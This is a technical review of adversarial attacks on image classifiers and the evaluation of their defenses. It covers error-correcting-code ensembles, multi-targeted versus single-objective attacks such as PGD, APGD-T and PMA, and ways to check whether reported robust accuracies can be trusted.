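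Zhang and colleagues built their own 16-bit ensemble, in which each network has one output and all the networks share their first six layers. They attacked it on 300 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with one randomly chosen target class, and succeeded on 98.6% of them. A version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, adapted to compare codeword scores instead of logits, succeeded on 92.6%. With 100 iterations and 5 search steps for λ, instead of 2,000 and 10, the adapted attack had succeeded on only 53.6%, so a short test would have made the defense look much stronger.

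These success rates can't be converted into robust accuracy at ε = 0.031, because the attack limits the overall size of the change and not the largest change to any pixel. The typical change had a root-mean-square value of about 0.012 per pixel. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed about 0.010 against an ordinary network, so the code increased the change needed by only about 20%.

Verma and Swami had also hoped that a user could recognize adversarial examples by their low probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues raised c from 0 to 5, the average probability of the wrong class rose from 0.546 to 0.993, while unaltered pictures averaged 0.908. The change also increased distortion by about 40% and slightly lowered the attack's success rate.

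The most recent attack on coded ensembles is by Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*. Their method treats the network as linear near the current picture and looks for the cheapest change that puts the target ahead of every other class. If f is the list of current outputs, d the change in those outputs and J the matrix of slopes that relates outputs to pixels, it solves

$$\min_d\; d^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} d \quad \text{subject to} \quad (f+d)\cdot(c_t - c_i) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every class } i$$

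where c_t and c_i are codewords. The first expression is the squared size of the smallest perturbation that produces the change d. The attack can therefore leave a stubborn bit alone if flipping others takes less distortion. The constraints again contain only differences between codewords, so for each rival class only the bits on which it differs from the target count. An evaluator who accepts any wrong class could keep just the constraint that compares the target with the true class and solve the problem once for each target.

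This attack succeeded on all 200 CIFAR-10 images tested with random targets. The 2020 attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 99% of them, with about 70% more mean squared distortion, and the adapted Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 49%. Tondi and colleagues didn't run PGD or AutoAttack because they considered these attacks unsuited to coded outputs without a new loss, although Tramèr and colleagues had already found a suitable loss for PGD. As a result, neither of these targeted studies gives a figure comparable to the drop from 57% to 5%.

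### Redesigned ensembles

Several groups have kept the code but changed the networks that predict its bits. In *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, Song, Kang and Tay propose training all the one-bit members together and having them share most of their layers. Giving each member a different column of bits doesn't guarantee that their tasks differ. If one column of the code table matches another with every bit flipped, the two members separate the classes in the same way, and a perturbation that fools one is likely to fool the other.

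The published 2021 version avoids the unstable logarithm and uses the margin loss, as Tramèr and colleagues had recommended. It reports 71.6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.04 for a 30-member ensemble, and 63.1% for Verma and Swami's 16-bit version.

Both figures look too high. Verma and Swami measured only 51.5% for their 16-bit version, with a smaller ε and the faulty loss. A larger ε and a better loss should have lowered that number. Song and colleagues tested their own design at ε = 0.03 with 200 steps of PGD and measured 59.6%. Any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.03 is also allowed at ε = 0.04, so if both tests used the same trained model, its true accuracy at 0.04 can't be above 59.6%. In that case, the attack that left accuracy at 71.6% missed adversarial examples for at least 12% of the pictures.

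Results for the two redesigns also conflict on whether members should share layers. In Song and colleagues' tests, sharing raised accuracy under PGD from 51.1% to 71.6%. They suspect that the version without sharing overfitted the training data because it had nearly 17 times as many parameters. In Philippon and Gagné's tests, sharing lowered accuracy. With a 16-bit code, cross-entropy as the loss, and success counted at any step, accuracy was 1.4% when four members shared layers, 7.1% when two did and 26.4% when none did. Their result deserves more weight because they tried several stronger versions of PGD, while the other comparison relies on the doubtful 71.6%.

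They also counted how many bits the attacks flipped. In their 16-bit code, codewords differ in at least eight bits, and the ensemble can misclassify an input once four are wrong. When members shared layers, the most common number of wrong bits was eight, so the attacks often changed the output to another codeword. With separate members, the counts were more spread out, with a small peak around four. Separate members evidently made it harder to flip many bits with one perturbation.

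That may make the choice of target more important, because the few members an attack can flip may not be the ones that separate the true class from the target. But Philippon and Gagné didn't target each class in turn or repeat their runs, so the true robust accuracy may be below 26.4%. They checked for gradient masking by increasing ε, and accuracy fell to about zero at 0.08. This rules out the kind of failure that left 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, but it doesn't show that the attack finds every adversarial example at 0.031. Counting an image as broken if any step of the attack succeeded had already lowered the cross-entropy result from 41.1% to 26.4%, without any change to the search.

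A full attack on this ensemble would be a cleaner test of multi-targeting than the 2020 test. The evaluator could keep the margin loss, count every run as successful if any of its steps succeeds, and compare nine targets with nine untargeted starts. Neither Tondi and colleagues nor the designers of later codes have done this.

Philippon and Gagné also combined their ensemble with adversarial training. Training on perturbations made against each member separately gave 41.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.2% for perturbations made against the whole ensemble. The derivation above suggests that this is because an attack on the whole ensemble needs to fool only some of the members, so the others train on pictures not meant to fool them. With more attack steps in training, the member-by-member method reached 44.2%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 80.7% to 75.2%. The accuracies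 under attack were measured with the same kind of untargeted attack, without random restarts.

Other work has focused on how to choose the codewords. Gupta and Amin, in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, treat this as an optimization problem and aim for accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial inputs. Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, let a network learn the codewords from the data. Their most robust version kept 14.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, while the version with the best accuracy on unaltered images, 90.3%, kept 3.2%. They tested only PGD and its single-step form, so a stronger attack would probably reduce accuracy further.

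Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, instead use the extra bits to detect tampering. Their system finds the class probabilities that best explain the predicted bits and measures the remaining disagreement. An unusual amount suggests that someone has altered the picture. They apply this to networks that label every pixel or locate objects. They cite Verma and Swami's reported gain in robustness but don't mention the 2020 attack that overturned it. An attack like that of Zhang and colleagues would be a demanding test for such a detector, because it pushes every bit toward the same codeword and so should leave little disagreement to measure.

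## Many target classes compared with a single objective

On CIFAR-10, a multi-targeted attack needs at least nine runs per image, and an evaluator could use those runs in other ways. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the error-correcting-code ensemble, they changed the loss, the targets and the restarts together, so their result doesn't show whether separate targets are the best use of the compute. Most comparisons that change fewer things at once are of attacks on single networks.

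### Two different baselines

Suppose one evaluator attacks every picture with a single target class, drawn at random. A second evaluator repeats the same runs and adds the other eight targets. The second attack can't do worse, because it includes all of the first attack's runs and a picture counts as broken if any run breaks it. This follows from how the evaluators count successes, so it is no evidence that separate targets are worth the extra computation.

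The guarantee no longer holds if both attacks get the same compute. Suppose "dog" is the only wrong class an attack can reach from a cat picture, and each start aimed at it succeeds 30% of the time. Nine starts aimed at "dog" then succeed 96% of the time, compared with 30% for one start at each of the nine wrong classes. But the evaluator rarely knows which class to pick, and a fixed target will be wrong for many pictures.

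Attacks on one random target can also give a misleading ranking of defenses. Gowal and colleagues compared two public ImageNet networks, a standard one and one with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal signals. The designers of the denoising network had found it more robust than the standard one when each attack aimed at a random class, and it also did better under ordinary PGD. Under MultiTargeted, the two were about equally robust. Gowal and colleagues suggest that attacks on the denoising network can reach fewer wrong classes. If so, an attack on a random target would be more likely to fail, and an attack using the margin loss would be more likely to move toward a class it can't reach, but an attacker who tries every class needs only one that works.

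The more useful baseline is a single-objective attack with the same compute. Let p be the probability that one start with the margin loss breaks a given picture, and q_t the probability that one start aimed at class t does. If all starts are independent, nine targets with one start each beat nine starts with the margin loss when

$$\prod_{t \ne y}(1 - q_t) < (1 - p)^9$$

The left side is the probability that every targeted run fails, and the right side is the probability that every margin run fails. Repeating both attacks raises both sides to the same power, so the condition does not depend on the number of rounds.

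If only one wrong class is reachable, its q has to exceed 1 − (1 − p)^9:

| Chance per start with the margin loss (p) | Chance per start that the one reachable target needs (q) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% |
| 13.3% | 72% |
| 50% | 99.8% |

Separate targets therefore help most on images that the margin loss almost never breaks. On a linear model, a run aimed at any reachable class always succeeds (q is 100%), which is why the MultiTargeted theorem holds. On a curved network, a run aimed at the right class can still stop at a low local maximum, so q may be too small to make up for the eight runs spent on other classes. Measurements are needed to tell which case applies to a real network.

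### Equal compute on trained networks

Gowal and colleagues ran this comparison on two public CIFAR-10 networks. One was the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. The other was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against robustness. Each attack had 180 runs of 1,000 steps per picture, and MultiTargeted used 20 of its runs on each of the nine wrong classes.

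Ordinary PGD left 44.51% accuracy on the first network, and MultiTargeted left 44.05%. On the TRADES network, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. The comparison somewhat favored ordinary PGD, since Gowal and colleagues tuned its settings for each network but used the same settings for MultiTargeted throughout.

Both attacks used the same 10,000 pictures, so differences of about half a point are less likely to be noise than if each attack had used its own sample. Gowal and colleagues also report the accuracy when a picture counts as broken if any of their attacks succeeds on it, which was 44.03% on the first network. Ordinary PGD can therefore have broken at most 2 pictures that MultiTargeted missed, while MultiTargeted broke at least 46 that ordinary PGD missed. On the TRADES network, the numbers are at most 2 and at least 63.

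Results on the TRADES network also show how much separate targets matter compared with other improvements:

| Attack on the TRADES network | Steps per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack listed on the public leaderboard | 1,000 | 56.53% |
| Tuned PGD, 20 starts of 50 steps | 1,000 | 54.05% |
| Tuned PGD, 180 starts of 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 53.70% |
| MultiTargeted, 20 starts per target | 180,000 | 53.07% |

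Better settings and more starts lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points without any extra steps. Multiplying the compute by 180 lowered it by only another 0.35 points, while switching to separate targets lowered it by 0.63 points with no further increase in compute. On this network, an evaluator should therefore tune the attack's settings first and, if the tuned attack stops improving, try separate targets before adding more restarts.

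The small gain from extra compute was typical. On four CIFAR-10 networks, Gowal and colleagues ran MultiTargeted with 20 starts per target class and ordinary PGD with the same total number of starts. As that number grew, accuracy under ordinary PGD stopped falling. On three of the four networks, MultiTargeted was already clearly stronger when it targeted only the two highest-scoring wrong classes. They also found that MultiTargeted with one start per target did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts.

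If p were 2.5%, 180 starts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, so p was probably lower for most of the pictures that ordinary PGD missed. The table above shows that for such pictures, the right target can be the better choice even if its success rate isn't high.

On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, ordinary PGD was instead the stronger attack. With 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps per picture for each attack, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.43%. Ordinary PGD succeeded on at least 22 pictures where MultiTargeted failed, and failed on at most 3 where MultiTargeted succeeded. Adding the margin loss to MultiTargeted's cycle used some extra compute and lowered accuracy to 88.36%, which was still higher than with ordinary PGD.

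Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal to this MNIST network being much less linear within ε than the CIFAR-10 networks. The number of starts then matters more than the choice of target, and they note that MultiTargeted can catch up if each target gets more starts.

The explanation fits the theorem, but the contrast between CIFAR-10 and MNIST alone is weak support for it, because the datasets differ in many other ways and the MNIST tests allow changes about ten times as large. The paper's own two MNIST networks provide better support, since MultiTargeted did worse on the larger, more curved network and slightly better on the smaller one. The evidence still covers only a handful of networks, all adversarially trained.

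### AutoAttack's targeted and untargeted parts

Croce and Hein tested the same choice on many more networks when they designed AutoAttack, though they matched compute less closely. They compared five random starts of APGD on the untargeted scaled logit difference with APGD-T, which runs once against each of nine target classes. At 100 steps per run, APGD used 500 steps and APGD-T used 900.

The targeted version, APGD-T, left lower accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeting also lowered accuracy in 29 of 32 cases for FAB, the attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The pattern again reversed on MNIST, where APGD-T was weaker on six of nine networks and stronger on two. The agreement with Gowal and colleagues is useful because the two groups used different losses and step-size rules.

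For the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the median gap between untargeted APGD and APGD-T was 2.75 points, several times the gaps that Gowal and colleagues measured. The larger gap is probably due more to a weak baseline than to APGD-T's 400 extra steps, since additional restarts usually achieve little. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, five starts with the untargeted scaled logit difference left 46.03% accuracy, while a single run with cross-entropy left 44.75%. APGD-T left 44.28%, which is 1.75 points lower than the first result and 0.47 lower than the second.

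Not every large gap disappears in this way. On three defenses whose designers had reported between 57% and 69% robust accuracy, the gap was about 12 points, and cross-entropy did even worse than the untargeted scaled logit difference. Here are the results for one run of APGD with cross-entropy, five of each other untargeted attack, and nine of APGD-T:

| Defense | Cross-entropy | Untargeted scaled logit difference | Untargeted FAB | APGD-T |
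|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 48.96% | 40.84% | 37.29% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 49.40% | 40.36% | 37.54% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 48.41% | 38.88% | 35.93% |

Untargeted FAB, which moves toward the nearest class boundary rather than the highest-scoring class, closed 70% to 76% of the gap between untargeted APGD and APGD-T. This would be expected if untargeted APGD kept moving toward a high-scoring class that it couldn't reach. The evidence is only suggestive, because FAB also searches differently from APGD. But it does show that an attack can get much of the benefit of separate targets by choosing among the classes more carefully.

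### A classifier guarded by one detector per class

Among combined models, the gain was clearest against a defense called asymmetrical adversarial training, another of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. It pairs an ordinary classifier with ten detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each detector learns, through adversarial training, to give low scores to perturbed pictures from other classes. When the classifier predicts "dog", the dog detector checks the picture, and the defense rejects it if the detector's score is below a threshold. An attack therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector for the predicted class.

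The designers tested the defense with a two-stage adaptive attack. It first maximized the classifier's margin loss until the prediction was wrong, then maximized the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. That score may not come from the predicted class's detector, which is the one the defense checks. Suppose the classifier now predicts "dog", the threshold is 1, and the dog and frog detectors give scores of −1 and 0.5. The attack works on the frog detector because its score is higher. It can raise that score to 2, which greatly improves the loss, but the defense will still reject the picture because the dog detector's score is below the threshold.

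Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a target class t at the start and used it in both stages. With z for the classifier's logits and h_t for the score of detector t, they maximized

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') & \text{while this is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where κ is a small positive constant that keeps the wrong prediction from being too fragile. Once the classifier predicts t by that margin, the attack stops working on the classifier, because the defense ignores how confident its prediction is. The attack ran for 100 steps against each wrong class and kept the best result. With a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered pictures, it cut robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 from the 30% under the designers' attack to 11%.

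A second version of the defense drops the classifier and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers attacked it by maximizing the highest wrong-class score, ignoring the score of the true class. An attack can do this by raising all ten scores equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized detector t's lead over every other detector until it was ahead, and then maximized its score alone. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

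With ordinary classifiers, as in the linear examples, separate targets help PGD avoid a leading wrong class that is a poor target. In this defense, they also made it easier to write a loss that matches the attacker's goal, because the classifier's prediction and the detector's score must refer to the same class. Tramèr and colleagues likewise conclude that a good targeted loss is sometimes easier to write than an untargeted one.

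The size of the drop still can't be attributed to the targets alone, because Tramèr and colleagues also changed the loss and don't say how much compute the designers' attack used. They considered an untargeted fix, a loss that would fool the classifier into any wrong class and then raise the score of whichever detector matched its current prediction. They rejected it because the prediction might switch from one wrong class to another, which would waste the progress made on the earlier detector. They report no test of this loss, although it would have been the natural baseline for measuring what the targets added.

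With the right loss, doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one further point. The designers' attack is therefore unlikely to have failed merely for lack of compute.

### No clean test on an ensemble

In another comparison, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack at ε = 0.02 on two versions of the ensemble that Pang and colleagues trained for diversity. The version trained only for diversity kept 0.18% accuracy under a single run of APGD with cross-entropy, so attacking target classes separately could lower it very little. The version that also used adversarial training, for which Pang and colleagues had reported 34.0%, kept 5.02% under the same attack and 1.74% under APGD-T.

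APGD-T therefore broke about two thirds of the images that had survived the cross-entropy attack. However, it also used a different loss and nine times as many steps. Tramèr and colleagues had shown on a version of this ensemble that longer runs and repeats matter a lot, so the extra steps may explain much of the difference.

Other attacks on ensembles provide even less evidence about targets. An untargeted attack was enough to break EMPIR. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* reported a large drop for a two-member ensemble, but the drop came from a loss adapted to that ensemble. Croce and Hein used only untargeted losses against defenses with a random component. One of these defenses, an ensemble of five noisy networks, kept 48.81% accuracy under cross-entropy and 45.56% under all of AutoAttack's attacks together.

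None of these studies isolates the effect of using separate targets against an ensemble, because none compares them with a single objective while keeping the type of loss and the compute the same. One reason to expect an effect is that members may favor different wrong classes, but the size of the effect is unknown. The gains of about half a point on single CIFAR-10 networks may be a poor guide, since those networks are close to linear and an ensemble that averages probabilities may not be.

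### Single attacks that come close

Several recent attacks try to match a loop over target classes with one run. The strongest results come from the probability margin attack, or PMA, which Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, introduced. It measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits, as p_max − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. They show that the gradient of this loss is a weighted sum:

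$$\nabla(p_{max} - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{max}\,\nabla(\log p_{max})$$

The first part is the gradient of cross-entropy, which lowers the true class without favoring a particular wrong class. The second part raises the leading wrong class. On the cat picture, with logits of 5.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog, the first part has six times the weight of the second, so the attack starts out much like cross-entropy. As "dog" catches up with "cat", the weights become equal, and the sum then points in the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary margin loss, which targets only the leading wrong class.

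PMA strengthens this pattern by splitting each run of 100 steps into two stages. The first 25 steps only lower p_y. Because PGD uses just the sign of the gradient, these are the same steps it would take with cross-entropy. The other 75 steps maximize the probability margin. The hybrid attack from Al-Najjar and Jelasity, which nearly matched a loop over targets, uses a similar idea.

Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the most robust public networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On every network, one 100-step run of PMA came within 0.37 points of AutoAttack, which takes 4,900 steps. PMA was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on two of the ten CIFAR-10 networks and tied on one. On one ImageNet network, it took 3% as long as AutoAttack. An older attack that alternates between losses was almost as strong as PMA, leaving accuracy 0.05 to 0.55 points higher on the CIFAR-10 networks.

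Dividing PMA's 100 steps among more starts made it weaker. On the six networks where Xie and colleagues tried this, five starts of 20 steps left accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than a single start of 100 steps. They didn't compare nine full-length starts of PMA with nine targets, so it isn't clear which would be stronger at equal compute.

After running PMA on the CIFAR-10 networks, Xie and colleagues lowered accuracy by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points with APGD-T, which attacks each target class separately. They recommend a combination of this kind, which was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 networks and took about a quarter of the time.

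The largest of these drops was on a combined model. It mixes the outputs of an accurate network with those of a robust one, and attacks disagreed about it more than about any other CIFAR-10 model in the test:

| Attack on the mixed CIFAR-10 model | Steps per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 100 | 74.96% |
| PMA | 100 | 68.43% |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 68.06% |
| PMA, then PGD with alternating losses | 200 | 67.96% |
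| PMA, then APGD-T | 1,000 | 67.91% |
| PMA and 16 other attacks | Several thousand | 67.07% |

On the other nine CIFAR-10 networks, PMA was at most 3 points stronger than cross-entropy, and all 17 attacks together lowered accuracy less than 0.2 points further than AutoAttack did. On the mixed model, these differences were 6.5 points and 1 point. A similar mixed model for ImageNet also showed the largest gap between PMA and AutoAttack in its group, both on the standard test pictures and on a sample of 10,000 pictures from the web. These are only two models, but they suggest that an attack reliable on single networks may be less reliable on combinations of networks.

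The mixed model also shows that the gain from APGD-T isn't necessarily due to its targets. When run after PMA, APGD-T lowered accuracy by a further 0.52 points, while an untargeted attack with alternating losses and a ninth as many steps lowered it by 0.47. Most of the gain seems to come from adding any attack that searches differently. On the other nine networks, APGD-T lowered accuracy more than the alternating losses did, but the difference was never more than 0.16 points.

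Like any margin between probabilities, PMA's loss can saturate when an ensemble's members are very confident. Xie and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks, so their results may not reveal this problem.

Combinations of attacks that look for the smallest successful change give mixed evidence. At the usual ε, the 12,000-pass combination from Scionis and colleagues, which relied almost entirely on untargeted runs and restarts, left an average of 51.2% accuracy on their 13 test networks. AutoAttack left 51.0%. It used about 5,100 passes on average because it can stop working on an image once the network misclassifies it. The combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on only five of the 13 networks.

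That small deficit doesn't prove that the combination needed more targets. Scionis and colleagues didn't optimize it for a single ε, and AutoAttack also includes a gradient-free search. The algorithm that divided the compute may also have undervalued targets. It couldn't give a lower-ranked class more compute than the class above it, so it could attack the fifth class only after spending at least as much compute on each of the first four. If the useful target was often a lower-ranked one, an algorithm that chose each step only by its immediate improvement might never have reached it.

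### The results side by side

In each row of the table, the figure before the slash is for the single-objective attack or the combination that relies mainly on restarts, and the figure after it is for the attack with separate targets. Only the first three rows compare attacks at equal compute.

| Study | Model | Attacks | Compute per picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues | Tuned PGD / MultiTargeted | 180,000 steps each | 44.51% / 44.05% |
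| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES | Tuned PGD / MultiTargeted | 180,000 steps each | 53.70% / 53.07% |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues | Tuned PGD / MultiTargeted | 1.8 million steps each | 88.21% / 88.43% |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues | APGD, untargeted scaled logit difference / APGD-T | 500 / 900 steps | 46.03% / 44.28% |
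| Croce and Hein | Diversity ensemble with adversarial training, ε = 0.02 | APGD, cross-entropy / APGD-T | 100 / 900 steps | 5.02% / 1.74% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Classifier with one detector per class | Designers' attack / one class and its detector at a time | Not reported / 900 steps | 30% / 11% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Detectors only | Designers' attack / one detector at a time | Not reported / 900 steps | 55% / 37% |
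| Xie and colleagues | Mixed CIFAR-10 model | PMA / AutoAttack | 100 / 4,900 steps | 68.43% / 68.06% |
| Al-Najjar and Jelasity | CIFAR-10 network | Refined hybrid / one run per target | 275 / 1,938 seconds for the whole test | 67.44% / 67.29% |
| Scionis and colleagues | Average of 13 networks | Restart-heavy combination / AutoAttack | 12,000 / about 5,100 network passes | 51.2% / 51.0% |

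## Checking whether an attack result can be trusted

An attack can make a defense look more or less robust than it is. If the attack misses adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is too high, as it was in the original tests of most defenses described so far. If the test counts pictures that break the rules as successful attacks, for example when a pixel changed by more than ε, measured accuracy is too low. The second mistake is easier to find, because anyone who has the attacked picture can measure the change and run the classifier again. A missed example leaves nothing to inspect, so evaluators have to look for signs that the attack is faulty.

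### Loss curves that have not levelled off

The easiest check is to plot the attack's loss after every step. Suppose the margin on the surviving pictures averages −1.8 at the start, −0.9 after 50 steps and −0.5 after 100. The attack gained 0.4 in its second half and would probably gain more in a longer run, so its result isn't final. The original ten-step attack on the diversity-trained ensemble was also too short.

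The plot should leave out pictures on which the attack has already succeeded, because their margins can rise far above zero and dominate the average. A multi-targeted attack also needs a separate curve for each target, because the margins may have levelled off in the runs targeting "dog" while still rising in the runs targeting "frog".

The loss curve can be flat even though the attack hasn't reached a peak. If saturated sigmoids make the gradient zero, the loss is flat from the first step, and an evaluator can confirm this by counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero. If runs from different starts level off at different losses, the loss has several peaks and more starts may help.

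### Accuracy that stays too high

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation limit ε, up to a value where accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on the change, an attack can always turn the picture into a real picture of another class, so if accuracy doesn't reach zero even at a large ε, the evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly. To save compute, they suggest a binary search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each picture.

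The coded ensemble's 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 failed this check, and similar results still pass peer review. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defense with a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attack can turn every image solid gray, which limits any ten-class classifier to about 10%. The defense's reported accuracy was also higher under attack (94%) than without one (83%). An attack can return the original picture unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack can't be higher than accuracy without one. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and accuracy fell to 0%.

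Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient-based ones, since the gradient-free attack has less information to use. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained it for one epoch at most. On CIFAR-10, one such model kept 88% accuracy under PGD with five restarts but only 1% under Square Attack. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, PGD was stronger than a version that estimates gradients from the scores. The models with the denoising network also kept accuracy above zero at ε = 1. Because the denoising network barely changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues could skip it when computing gradients, and PGD then reduced accuracy to 0%.

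### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test is to modify the defense so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test picture:

1. Draw 999 random points inside the allowed region and one at a corner, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε.
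2. Run them all through the defense's network without its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with only two classes, which puts the original picture and the 999 inner points in one class and the corner point in the other. Skip the picture if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier and record whether it reaches the second class within ε.

The corner point is a known adversarial example, so an attack that fails has missed an example that exists. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required the attack to succeed on 95% of them. They also scaled the new layer's scores to the range of the old ones, so that an attack that works poorly with very large logits would also work poorly here. As a control, they tried a few hundred random points per image. If random guessing succeeds almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy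 to be informative.

For Verma and Swami's ensemble, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the last layers with an ensemble of two-class layers. They tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. One of the eleven was for a defense by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken, and it found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had left the network's batch-normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals, in training mode, so the model changed while the attack was running. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted example every time, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

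The test wrongly passed the original evaluation of EMPIR, the mixed-precision voting ensemble. The attack worked, but the code gave it the ensemble's predicted label instead of the true label. The attack could therefore push the ensemble toward the right answer on pictures it already got wrong. The test missed this mistake because its two-class classifier is right about every original picture, so the mistake has no effect on it.

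The test has only two classes, so it also can't reveal a poor choice of target, which matters for multi-targeted attacks. With just one wrong class to aim at, an attack that usually chases the wrong target could still get a perfect score. The test can expose bad gradients, poor step sizes and short runs, but to check the choice of target, an evaluator still needs to run the full list of targets on a sample of pictures that survived the attack.

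An attack with a low score can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses also scored below 95%. The adversarial examples they found are real, so their successes count, but a stronger attack might find more.

### The CrossMax rule and its gradients

The evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) erred in both directions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed the defense's merging rule, CrossMax, because an attacker can defeat an average by fooling one member so strongly that its logits dominate. CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits. For each class, it then subtracts the highest resulting value across members. The class's final score is the median over members, or the third-highest value when the members are layers of one network.

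Here is an example with three members, the third of which an attack has fooled:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Member 2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Member 3 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The average predicts "dog" because of member 3, while CrossMax predicts "cat". But CrossMax also makes gradients much less useful. The −2.0 for "dog" comes entirely from member 1, and small changes in the other two members don't affect it. The score for "cat" stays at exactly zero under small changes in any member. A PGD step to raise "dog" above "cat" therefore targets only one member. When another member becomes the median, the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted attackers to face a target that shifts in this way, but it also means that a failed gradient attack is weak evidence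 of robustness.

They tried the rule on ten ordinary networks at ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% without the two subtractions and 22% with both in the right order. The networks were the same each time, so the gain came from the rule. The rule may have limited the influence of fooled members or masked the gradients that the attack uses. They thought masking very unlikely, but these figures fit both explanations.

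For their best models without adversarial training, they reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They used AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, which runs two gradient attacks, neither of which targets specific classes. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then evaluated a simpler version of the defense. Its pass rate in the planted-example test was only 60%, which was reason enough to distrust the 61.8% accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Their adaptive attack, which replaced CrossMax with a mean, lowered the accuracy to 11.3%.

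The listed changes don't include a separate run for each wrong class. A better substitute for the merging rule and better gradients were enough to lower accuracy by about 50 points. Targeting more classes might have lowered it further, but clearly wasn't the decisive step against this ensemble.

### Perturbations that grew past the limit

The first version of that evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains why that figure was wrong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with separate code that tracked the size of every change, got different results, and found the cause in the attackers' code.

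The attack ran PGD in several rounds. Within each round, the code kept every pixel value within 8/255 of its value at the start of the round. But each new round started from the previous round's output and measured the limit from there, not from the original picture. Fort measured a largest change of 8/255 after the first round, then 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255. After n rounds the change could reach 8n/255, so the default 20 rounds allowed 160/255. One picture Fort shows had changed by 83/255, about ten times the limit, and the damage is obvious.

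Jie Zhang, the attack paper's first author, confirmed the error by email in December 2024, and coauthor Florian Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. Tramèr and Carlini, another coauthor, had helped write much of the standard advice on evaluating defenses, so even experienced researchers can make this kind of error.

The two sides still draw different conclusions. Fort argues that the defense keeps meaningful robustness when attacks stay within the limit, and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That figure is for a stronger model than the attackers tested. The model they tested came from a quick public demonstration, and their corrected result within the limit is 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

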